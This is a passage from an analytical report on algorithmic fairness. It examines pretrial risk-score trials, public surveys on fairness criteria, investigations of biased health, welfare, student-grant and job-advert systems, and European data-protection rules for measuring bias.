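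The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reaches a similar conclusion. Among defendants whom the PSA rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share released on a signature fell from 58 to 45 percent when judges saw the rating. Yet 28 percent of cases with the PSA led to new criminal activity, compared with 27 percent without it. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly.

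Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect". That slightly overstates the result, since a trial can miss small effects, and a change in a racial gap is especially hard to detect because it involves comparing four groups instead of two. Their best guesses at an explanation are that the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County and that bail itself hardly changed behaviour. By their estimate, only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes through bail.

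This also shows a limit in how Ben-Michael and colleagues count correct decisions. They treat cash bail as correct for anyone who would reoffend if released on a signature, even someone who would also reoffend after paying bail. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose considering what a person would do under each decision. Bail makes no difference for people who would reoffend under both decisions or under neither. It prevents crime by people who would reoffend only if bail is not required, and causes crime by people who would reoffend only if it is.

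Imai and colleagues use a sister trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, whereas in Dane County the PSA usually recommended the harsher outcome when it and the judge disagreed. Utah judges required cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases when they did not see the PSA, and in 46.1 percent when they did. Among defendants whom the PSA recommended releasing, the share required to post cash bail fell from about 80 to 72 percent. Judges in different courts can therefore respond very differently to the same score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's measured effect would change if judges responded to scores in other ways.

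### Human oversight as a safeguard

Many people want a human to make the final decision so that someone can correct the score's mistakes and answer for the outcome, and some philosophers would want this even if the score made no mistakes. The evidence on whether humans correct mistakes is mixed, and it suggests that the benefit depends a great deal on who oversees the score. Dane County's judges did better than the PSA alone, so removing them would have caused some harmless people to lose money or liberty. But in another court system, 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information that it lacked.

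Human decision-makers do not necessarily protect freedom either. In Utah and Kentucky, judges often used their discretion to demand bail from people whom the recommendation would have released. McKay reports that in 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who had been arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial. Because recommendations limit this discretion in practice, a lenient one can increase liberty and a harsh one can reduce it. Albright cites a study of American immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release, though the risk predictions changed at the same time.

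If Albright is right about blame, recommendations work partly by making judges less accountable for their decisions. The legislature can say that judges were free to disagree, and a judge can say that the legislature recommended release. In Kentucky, this weaker accountability probably had the benefit of keeping people out of jail. But fear of blame can also push officials towards detention. Albright reports that a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after an accused man freed on low bail went on to kill, and that the mismatch between the bail and the man's risk assessment added to the backlash. An official who expects that treatment will be reluctant to override a high score, even one that is plainly wrong.

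Companies sometimes argue that a biased recommendation does little harm because a professional weighs it against other information. Albright quotes this defence from the maker of a health-care algorithm that was less likely to refer Black patients for extra care than equally sick white patients. The Kentucky results count against this defence, because advice influenced judges who had plenty of other facts. The University of Washington hiring experiment also counts against it, because participants followed biased recommendations.

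An agency that relies on oversight should therefore test final decisions as well as scores. It needs to record each recommendation, what the official decided and why, and then compare override rates across groups and officials. The recorded reasons should be specific, because a reason such as "flight risk" is hard for a defendant to contest or an auditor to check.

### Which criterion people say they prefer

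Since no system can satisfy every criterion, some researchers have asked the public to choose. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each participant compared up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms and said which one in each pair was more discriminatory. Pictures showed the race, sex, predicted outcome and true outcome of ten people. Both algorithms in a pair had the same overall accuracy. A program chose each new pair to narrow down which of four criteria best explained the person's answers: demographic parity, predictive parity, equal accuracy between groups or equal false negative rates between groups.

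Demographic parity matched the choices of 80 percent of participants in the crime scenario and 73 percent in the cancer scenario. Predictive parity matched the choices of 2 percent in the crime scenario and none in the cancer scenario. The researchers had expected people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

The result is less secure than those percentages suggest. Demographic parity is the easiest of the four measures to see in a picture, because participants can count the predictions and ignore the true outcomes. One typical participant objected that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". To remove this advantage, the researchers ran a smaller version that calculated all four measures for the participants. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario, which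 Srivastava and colleagues wrongly call a majority. The main test also left out equal false positive rates, the criterion at the centre of the COMPAS dispute.

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 American online workers to imagine a city choosing between two models for granting bail. Each model equalized one property between Black and white defendants and left another unequal. For example, one model might mistakenly deny bail to 35 percent of each group, and the second model to 45 percent of one group and 24 percent of the other. The rates were partly based on the COMPAS data. Participants compared two of four properties: equal accuracy, equal false positive rates, equal chances of getting bail, and not using race as an input.

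Here people preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, by 57 to 18 percent when the unequal rates disadvantaged Black defendants and by 54 to 15 percent when they disadvantaged white defendants. The rest were unsure. People also preferred equal false positive rates to equal chances of bail, by 47 to 16 percent, but only when white defendants were disadvantaged. In the other nine of the twelve versions, participants showed no significant preference, and at least 24 percent favoured each side.

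Harrison and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the anger over COMPAS, which they describe as having equalized accuracy at the expense of false positive rates. But a system can equalize both if it gives up predictive parity. The survey did not offer that option, so we cannot tell from the answers whether people would accept equal false positive rates if a flag then meant a different risk for each race.

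Most participants did not want either model. A significant majority preferred a human judge in eight of the twelve versions and a model in none. About three quarters of the explanations for preferring a judge mentioned the ability to consider each case individually, and 29 percent mentioned accountability or ethics. The trials above suggest that people may expect more of judges than judges deliver, but participants in the survey were not asked how they would feel about a judge whose errors they could see.

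### Why the answers change

The two surveys worded their questions differently. "Which is more discriminatory?" leads people to look for unequal treatment, whereas a description of people "mistakenly denied bail" draws attention to errors. Some participants also distinguished "fair" from "unbiased". In Harrison and colleagues' survey, 39 percent rated at least one model as largely unbiased but not very fair. One explained that a model that mistakenly denied bail to 35 percent of each race treated the races equally but still had a high error rate.

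In an online study with 80 participants, switching between text and a scatterplot changed how fair people found the predictors. Other participants rated a model's predictions as less fair than an analyst's, although the predictions were identical. People also consider what they believe caused a gap, which a criterion based only on rates cannot capture.

People's preferences also depend on the stakes. Srivastava and colleagues offered people three algorithms, ranging from one that was 94 percent accurate overall (99 percent for men and 89 percent for women) to one that was 86 percent accurate for both sexes. More people chose accuracy over equality when the algorithm diagnosed skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu, and more did so for jail sentences than for bail. People who prefer demographic parity when algorithms are equally accurate may therefore not prefer it when equality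 reduces accuracy.

People's judgments of whether a model is fair can depend on which race it favours, even when the numbers are the same. Harrison and colleagues found that 81 percent of participants considered a model fair if it ignored race and granted bail to more Black than white defendants, but opinion was divided when the same model favoured white defendants. They also describe an earlier survey about dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants, in which people rated giving everything to the applicant with the better repayment record as fairer than an equal split only when that applicant was Black. In another survey, support for using race as an input rose from 17 to 42 percent when people learned that it made predictions more accurate.

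Most respondents are not affected by the decisions they are asked about. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents might have answered differently if the algorithm could have judged them. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience with bail decisions significantly affected which facts people thought a bail algorithm could fairly use. This complicates surveys of online workers. In Srivastava and colleagues' sample, 74 percent were liberal, compared with a third of Americans, although demographic parity was nearly as popular among the conservatives as among the liberals.

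### Whether a majority can settle the choice

The case for asking the public is that mathematics cannot choose between the criteria and experts have no special authority over the values involved. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a theory of fairness can do good only if it reflects people's sense of justice. Experts also guess wrong about what people think, as the failed predictions in that study show. Another issue is multiplicity, in which several equally good models disagree about the same person, making some predictions arbitrary. Researchers and philosophers had called this a fairness problem without checking whether the people affected agreed, so Meyer, Kim and colleagues surveyed lay people about it in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*.

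A majority vote may not settle which criterion to use, because there may be no majority, as in most of Harrison and colleagues' comparisons, or several that contradict each other. Suppose a third of voters rank equal false positive rates first, equal chances of bail second and equal accuracy third. Another third rank equal chances of bail first, equal accuracy second and equal false positive rates third. The rest rank equal accuracy first, equal false positive rates second and equal chances of bail third. Two thirds then prefer equal false positive rates to equal chances of bail, two thirds prefer equal chances of bail to equal accuracy, and two thirds prefer equal accuracy to equal false positive rates. If the criteria are put to a vote two at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which one wins.

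A majority can also choose a rule that burdens other people. About 8 percent of Kentucky's residents were Black in 2010, but 16 percent of the defendants in Albright's data were, and most residents never face a bail judge. Fairness criteria exist partly to protect people who would lose such a vote. It would help to give more weight to the views of people the system assesses, as Amsterdam tried to do by consulting welfare recipients. But future victims of crime also have a stake, and nobody can identify them in advance to ask for their views.

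Public opinion is more useful as evidence for officials who must still justify their choice. To provide that evidence, surveys need to show respondents the consequences of a criterion, such as how many more people would be jailed or how many more crimes would be committed under it. Researchers should also check whether the answers change with the wording or the disadvantaged group. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues add that oversight bodies should be diverse in more than one respect, and their results suggest that these should include politics and experience of the courts.

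## Investigations of systems in use

Investigators of a system in use have to examine together its records, the outcome it predicts, the staff who act on its predictions and the officials who answer for it. Investigations of American hospitals, Amsterdam's welfare office, Dutch fraud controls and Facebook's job adverts all found that the systems burdened or excluded some groups more than others. The conflict between fairness criteria was not the main cause in any of these cases.

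### A health score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals use commercial risk scores to decide which patients with complex illnesses to offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools, at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the extra-care programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th, it asked their doctors to consider the programme.

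The researchers had unusually full access to a commercial system. For 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, they had the insurance claims that went into the score, the scores, the outcome the designers had chosen to predict, and later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The hospital treated the score as a measure of need, so the researchers tested whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

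The designers had trained the score to predict spending, without using race, and it did pass a calibration test for that outcome. In the top 5 percent of scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even a perfect forecast of spending would have understated how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poor access to transport, demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors as causes, but did not measure how much each contributes.

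The researchers tested the effect of the target by training three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
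| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When a model predicted illness instead of spending, the share of Black patients in the selected group nearly doubled, and the group had more of the illness that the programme is meant to manage.

A more famous figure from the study is that removing the bias would raise the proportion of Black patients among those put forward automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real score has to predict, and it never moved sick white patients above the threshold. The retrained models are therefore a better guide to what a new score could achieve.

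Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

The designers had reason to predict cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money, and other companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They then began work on a better score for a future version of the product.

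### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

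The city gave the code and several versions of the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them and returned group totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

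| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applications in the data and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. With base rates that far apart, no realistic model could have produced equal figures for both groups in every row.

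The city chose the second row. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal share of it. They rejected the last row because they thought it gave too much weight to efficiency. Equalizing the city's measure does not equalize the false positive rate, although the two are easy to confuse. If the city had equalized its measure at 13.7 percent, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch one.

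In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few institutions do before introducing a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

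To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and deserving investigation in the training data, and the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

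Other gaps became much larger, including the difference in the share of flags that were wrong and the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not examined. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. The theorems do not prove this, because better predictions can reduce the total bias, but reweighting adds no information about applicants.

In the pilot, which ran from June to August 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely than theirs to uncover a problem. It now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

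The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the threshold might not have removed the new bias. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or chance may have played a part. For example, if 800 women and 800 men applied and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often. A model that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

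The published accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' methodology says that the model had fully replaced them. If so, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers comes from comparing results for different applicants.

Welfare recipients had objected long before these results. In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of recipients and their advocates. The city dropped some variables, including age, in response to their criticism, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. This objection did not depend on how the model treated different groups,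 so no choice of fairness criterion could have met it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model corrected for nationality might still discriminate against other groups, such as migrant women.

The city went ahead, and told its elected council only in the month the pilot was due to begin. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said that he would have found such bias very hard to justify. Some of the team had wanted another year of testing. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

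### Childcare benefits and student grants

Amsterdam was trying to avoid repeating the national childcare benefits scandal. Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefits fraud. They used an algorithm to build risk profiles, and most of the accused parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the country's data protection authority found the tax office's approach, including its algorithms, "unlawful, discriminatory and contrary to privacy legislation".

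Parliament then told ministries and agencies to check whether they used birthplace, nationality or other signs of origin, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data*. That check could easily have missed the problem at DUO, the agency that pays student grants, because its algorithm used no such data.

DUO paid more to students who lived away from their parents, and it wanted to catch those who only pretended to. From 2012 to 2023 it used a scoring rule to help select students for investigation, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection*. The rule gave higher scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students registered close to their parents' address. Staff then decided whom to examine further, and inspectors visited students at home.

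According to *DUO CUB*, by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, journalists reported in June 2023 that more than 95 percent of the students appealing against DUO's decisions had a migration background. The figure was alarming but hard to interpret, because students who appeal may differ from those DUO checks. The education minister stopped the use of the algorithm and commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate, while DUO turned to Algorithm Audit.

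PwC found indirect discrimination. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), PwC also found that staff had contributed, because the way they chose students led to more checks in areas with many immigrants. Algorithm Audit would not give a verdict on discrimination until it had data on students' migration background, according to a document in the Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. Until then, investigators had worked from surnames and estimates.

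Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing data in 2024. Students of non-European descent had received more home visits than others even when their risk scores were low, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). If students with similar scores got different numbers of visits, the scoring rule cannot fully explain the difference, and the staff's choices are the most likely other cause. The rule may still have contributed, because students of non-European descent also tended to score higher on its three factors.

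In November 2024, according to Computable, the data protection authority found that the scoring was discriminatory and unlawful because these factors had no objective justification. DUO had also never evaluated whether the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

The DUO case shows the difference between explaining how a score was calculated and justifying the rule behind it. The score used three factors, so anyone who knew the rule could work out why a student's score was high, whereas many machine-learning models are too complex for that. But DUO could not explain why a vocational student deserved more suspicion than a university student. The students had even less information. One who complained of discrimination in 2021 heard nothing until the broadcaster NOS contacted DUO two years later, according to DutchNews.nl's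 *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023). DUO then telephoned to apologize and admitted that it had paid too little attention to earlier signals. The government apologized in 2024.

None of these findings depended on comparing error rates. Calculating those rates would have required knowing which unvisited students were breaking the rules. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry, observe that many legal and professional frameworks use comparisons of selection rates because these need no data on true outcomes. They recommend first checking whether base rates differ, which at DUO would have meant visiting a random sample of students.

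### Who sees a job advert

Global Witness, a campaign group, tested Facebook by buying job adverts. It reported that in its first British test, men made up 96 percent of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75 percent of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95 percent of those who saw an advert for nursery nurses and 77 percent of those who saw one for psychologists.

The group later ran similar tests in the Netherlands, France and other countries. It asked only that Facebook show the adverts to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and Facebook picked the users it predicted were most likely to click, according to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (2026) reports that in France, women made up 93 percent of the audience for preschool teacher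 adverts and 6 percent for mechanic adverts.

This tests demographic parity in who sees a job ad. Global Witness did not know which users were qualified or looking for work, so it could not test any criterion based on errors. It also could not tell why Facebook's system showed the ads to these audiences. The system may have learned from past clicks, and advertisers of other products may also have outbid Global Witness to reach one sex.

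Meta, Facebook's owner, first replied that it forbids advertisers to target job adverts by gender. This did not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted its adverts by gender. Meta argued to the French equality body that its system simply finds the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand would advertise in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one.

The comparison is partly valid, since a system that predicts clicks accurately may be calibrated for both sexes. But an employer who picks a magazine chooses its audience, whereas these adverts were open to all adults. A woman can also see the adverts in a sports magazine by buying it, but she cannot ask to see a vacancy she does not know exists.

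Ranking people by interest can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose Facebook has equal numbers of male and female users, and 3 percent of the men and 2 percent of the women would click on an advert for a mechanic's job. If the system has no other data about them and the employer pays for 1,000 views, the system gets the most clicks by showing the advert to 1,000 men. Women make up 40 percent of the people who would click, but none of them sees the advert. Real systems have more data about each user, so the split is less extreme. Global Witness feared that Facebook was amplifying existing inequality in this way, but testing that would require data on users' interest in the jobs.

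The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights nevertheless ruled against Meta in February 2025. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the institute held that the tests created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, which Meta had failed to refute, and that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. The French body reached the same conclusion that October and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. NDTV reported that Meta disagreed and was assessing its options. In the United States, Meta had already settled a Justice Department case by agreeing to build, under court supervision, a system that reduces such disparities in housing adverts only.

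### Where the trouble came from

Amsterdam's officials were the only ones who openly weighed one criterion against another, and their choice did change how the errors were distributed. But in the pilot, Smart Check failed on the measure they had chosen and was no better at finding faulty applications. Another criterion would not have fixed these problems, whose more likely causes are old investigations that did not resemble ordinary applications and labels that the city admitted were open to interpretation.

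The health score and Facebook's advert system both predicted the wrong thing. The health score predicted spending and Facebook's system predicted clicks, which are both easy to record. But hospitals wanted to find ill people, and job adverts are supposed to reach people who could do the job. Changing what the health score predicted removed most of its bias. Facebook's target is harder to replace, because a platform seldom has data on who would make a good mechanic. The dispute over Facebook's adverts also involves conflicting fairness criteria, since Meta defends accurate prediction of interest while its critics want more equal audiences.

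The main failure at DUO was a lack of accountability. DUO used a rule with three factors for 11 years, although it had never evaluated the rule and could not justify it. Human judgment did not remedy the problems in these systems. DUO's staff made the disparity worse, the hospital's doctors barely reduced the one in their system, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own.

### What outside investigators can establish

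How much the investigators could prove depended on what they could see.

| System | Evidence available | What it could establish | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook job adverts | Sex of the people who saw each advert | Unequal audiences | Why the audiences differed |
| DUO checks | The rule, the selections and group data on migration background | Unequal burdens, from both the rule and the staff | How many unvisited students broke the rules |
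| Smart Check | Model, code and group totals of right and wrong flags | Any criterion based on those totals | Whether the city's totals and labels were right |
| Health score | Claims, scores, target and later health | The cause, and the effect of a different target | Which patients would benefit most from the programme |

Outside tests are good at detecting unequal results, and anyone can run one without the company's permission, but they reveal little about the causes. The Dutch ruling against Meta partly makes up for this, because once a test had raised a presumption of discrimination, Meta had to refute it, as the company that held the data.

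Reporters can test more when they have access to the model. Amsterdam's disclosure let them invent a welfare applicant and see how Smart Check would score that person. *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes a two-year effort to get the training data, model file and code for another European city's system. Even with the model, reporters cannot measure how often it is wrong about real people unless they also have real outcomes, so they needed Amsterdam's officials to run their tests.

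That arrangement protected applicants' privacy, but the reporters had to trust the city. They saw no sign of tampering, and the totals largely agreed with internal reports. But the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and some figures differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. An independent auditor with secure access to the individual records could have investigated why.

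Investigations also cover only the systems someone decides to examine. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias. As Napolitano notes, people cannot contest a decision they cannot see, and the Facebook case came to light because a campaign group investigated.

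The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's first test is a partial exception, since it showed the model's bias before a flag could harm anyone. But the corrected model looked fair on the same kind of test and then failed on live applications. A city that relies on such a test therefore also has to keep counting errors by group after the system goes into use.

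## Data protection and the measurement of fairness

Comparing how a system treats two groups requires data on who belongs to each. In the Dutch student-grant case, investigators relied on surnames and estimates until the national statistics office supplied data on migration background. A simplified example from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows why an institution cannot avoid this problem by never recording people's groups. A lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and does not know who belongs to which. It approves everyone from a high-income neighbourhood and refuses everyone from a low-income one.

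| | Group A | Group B | What the lender sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood, all approved | 70 | 30 | 100 approved |
| Low-income neighbourhood, all refused | 30 | 70 | 100 refused |
| Approval rate | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The neighbourhood acts as a proxy for group, so the groups' approval rates differ by 40 points even though the lender has no data on groups. The lender also cannot detect the gap, because its records would look the same if each group were split evenly between the two neighbourhoods and both groups had an approval rate of 50 percent.

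### What European law allows

The minimization rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, limits organizations to personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. A lender that can predict repayment without asking about ethnicity therefore needs a separate reason to ask, such as a fairness test. Minimization can also burden groups unequally. *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs* (2020) describes a trade-off between equal accuracy and equal privacy: if one group's outcomes are harder to predict, its members may have to reveal more about themselves to get equally accurate decisions.

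The stricter rule is Article 9, which prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. These categories include data that reveals a person's race, ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical convictions or union membership. They also include genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and information about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European employer can compare its treatment of men and women much more easily than its treatment of ethnic groups.

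The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception for testing, but only for providers (developers) of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and welfare. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this exception with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers systems that are not high-risk, as well as deployers, the organizations that use a system. One reason given in the Omnibus is that biased scoring tools for permits or licences can keep groups from public services.

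Anyone who uses the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorized people, bound by confidentiality, can see the data, and the organization documents their access.
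- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed these data.

According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The adopted text applies the strict necessity requirement to everyone. It also limits the newly covered organizations to using the exception for biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a does not require these organizations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have that duty, but it will not apply before December 2027.

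The deletion rule suits a single test better than continuous monitoring. Amsterdam's welfare model looked fair after its correction but then failed on live applications. A city in that position would need new data and a new justification for each check. Separate thresholds for each group fit the rule even less well, because the system would need data on every future applicant's group.

A separate proposal to change the GDPR itself includes an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes this exception from Article 4a, which permits deliberate use of sensitive data to test for bias. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that member states agreed on their position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026. The privacy group noyb (2026) objects that the changes create "massive loopholes for AI".

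### Estimating group membership

American law requires lenders to collect applicants' race for mortgages but generally bars them from doing so for other loans. Regulators therefore often estimate race from names and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe the standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each race, it multiplies the share of people with the applicant's surname who are of that race by the share of people of that race who live in the applicant's area. It then scales the products so that they add up to one.

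Suppose half of the people with a given surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of the group living in the area gives a ratio of 3 to 1, so someone with that surname in that area has an estimated 75 percent chance of being Black. The method assumes that within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

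According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG misclassifies 15.1 percent of voters in Florida and often classifies minority voters in affluent areas as white. Such errors are related to income, and therefore to loan decisions. If an auditor of the lender above assigned everyone to the more likely group for their neighbourhood, everyone labelled group A would be approved and everyone labelled group B refused. The measured gap would be 100 percentage points instead of 40.

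Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly, so that each person in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives the right answer for that lender but not for every lender. In the table below, the second lender approves B applicants 10 points more often than their A neighbours (80 against 70 percent in the high-income neighbourhood and 30 against 20 percent in the low-income one). The third lender does the reverse.

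| Lender | True gap in favour of A | Gap if everyone is assigned to the likelier group | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores group | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B among neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favours A among neighbours | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The probabilities capture the part of the gap that comes from where people live. They understate the gap when a lender favours members of the advantaged group over their neighbours, which is what a regulator would most want to detect. Kallus and colleagues (2022), whose work Xin and colleagues describe, therefore calculate the full range of gaps that the records allow. For the third lender, neighbourhood totals alone allow any gap from 86 points in favour of A to 6 points in favour of B.

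Xin and colleagues show that classification errors distort a comparison even when they are unrelated to the outcome, because each estimated group includes people from other groups. Suppose Black drivers pay $100 more for insurance than white drivers. If 80 percent of the people classified as Black and 10 percent of those classified as white are actually Black, the measured difference is only $70. In insurance data from North Carolina, the errors also varied with neighbourhood wealth and racial composition, which could make measured gaps larger or smaller than those based on self-reported race.

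More information can make estimates more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. *ℓBISG* (2026) tested a newer version of the method by estimating the share of each racial group registered as Democrats. Adding first names cut the average error for Black voters from 2.3 to 0.8 points in Florida and from 2.6 to 1.4 points in North Carolina, but increased it for one of the four groups in Florida and two in North Carolina. In Europe, Article 9 probably still applies when ethnicity is estimated, because it covers data "revealing" ethnic origin.

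### Differential privacy and exact fairness

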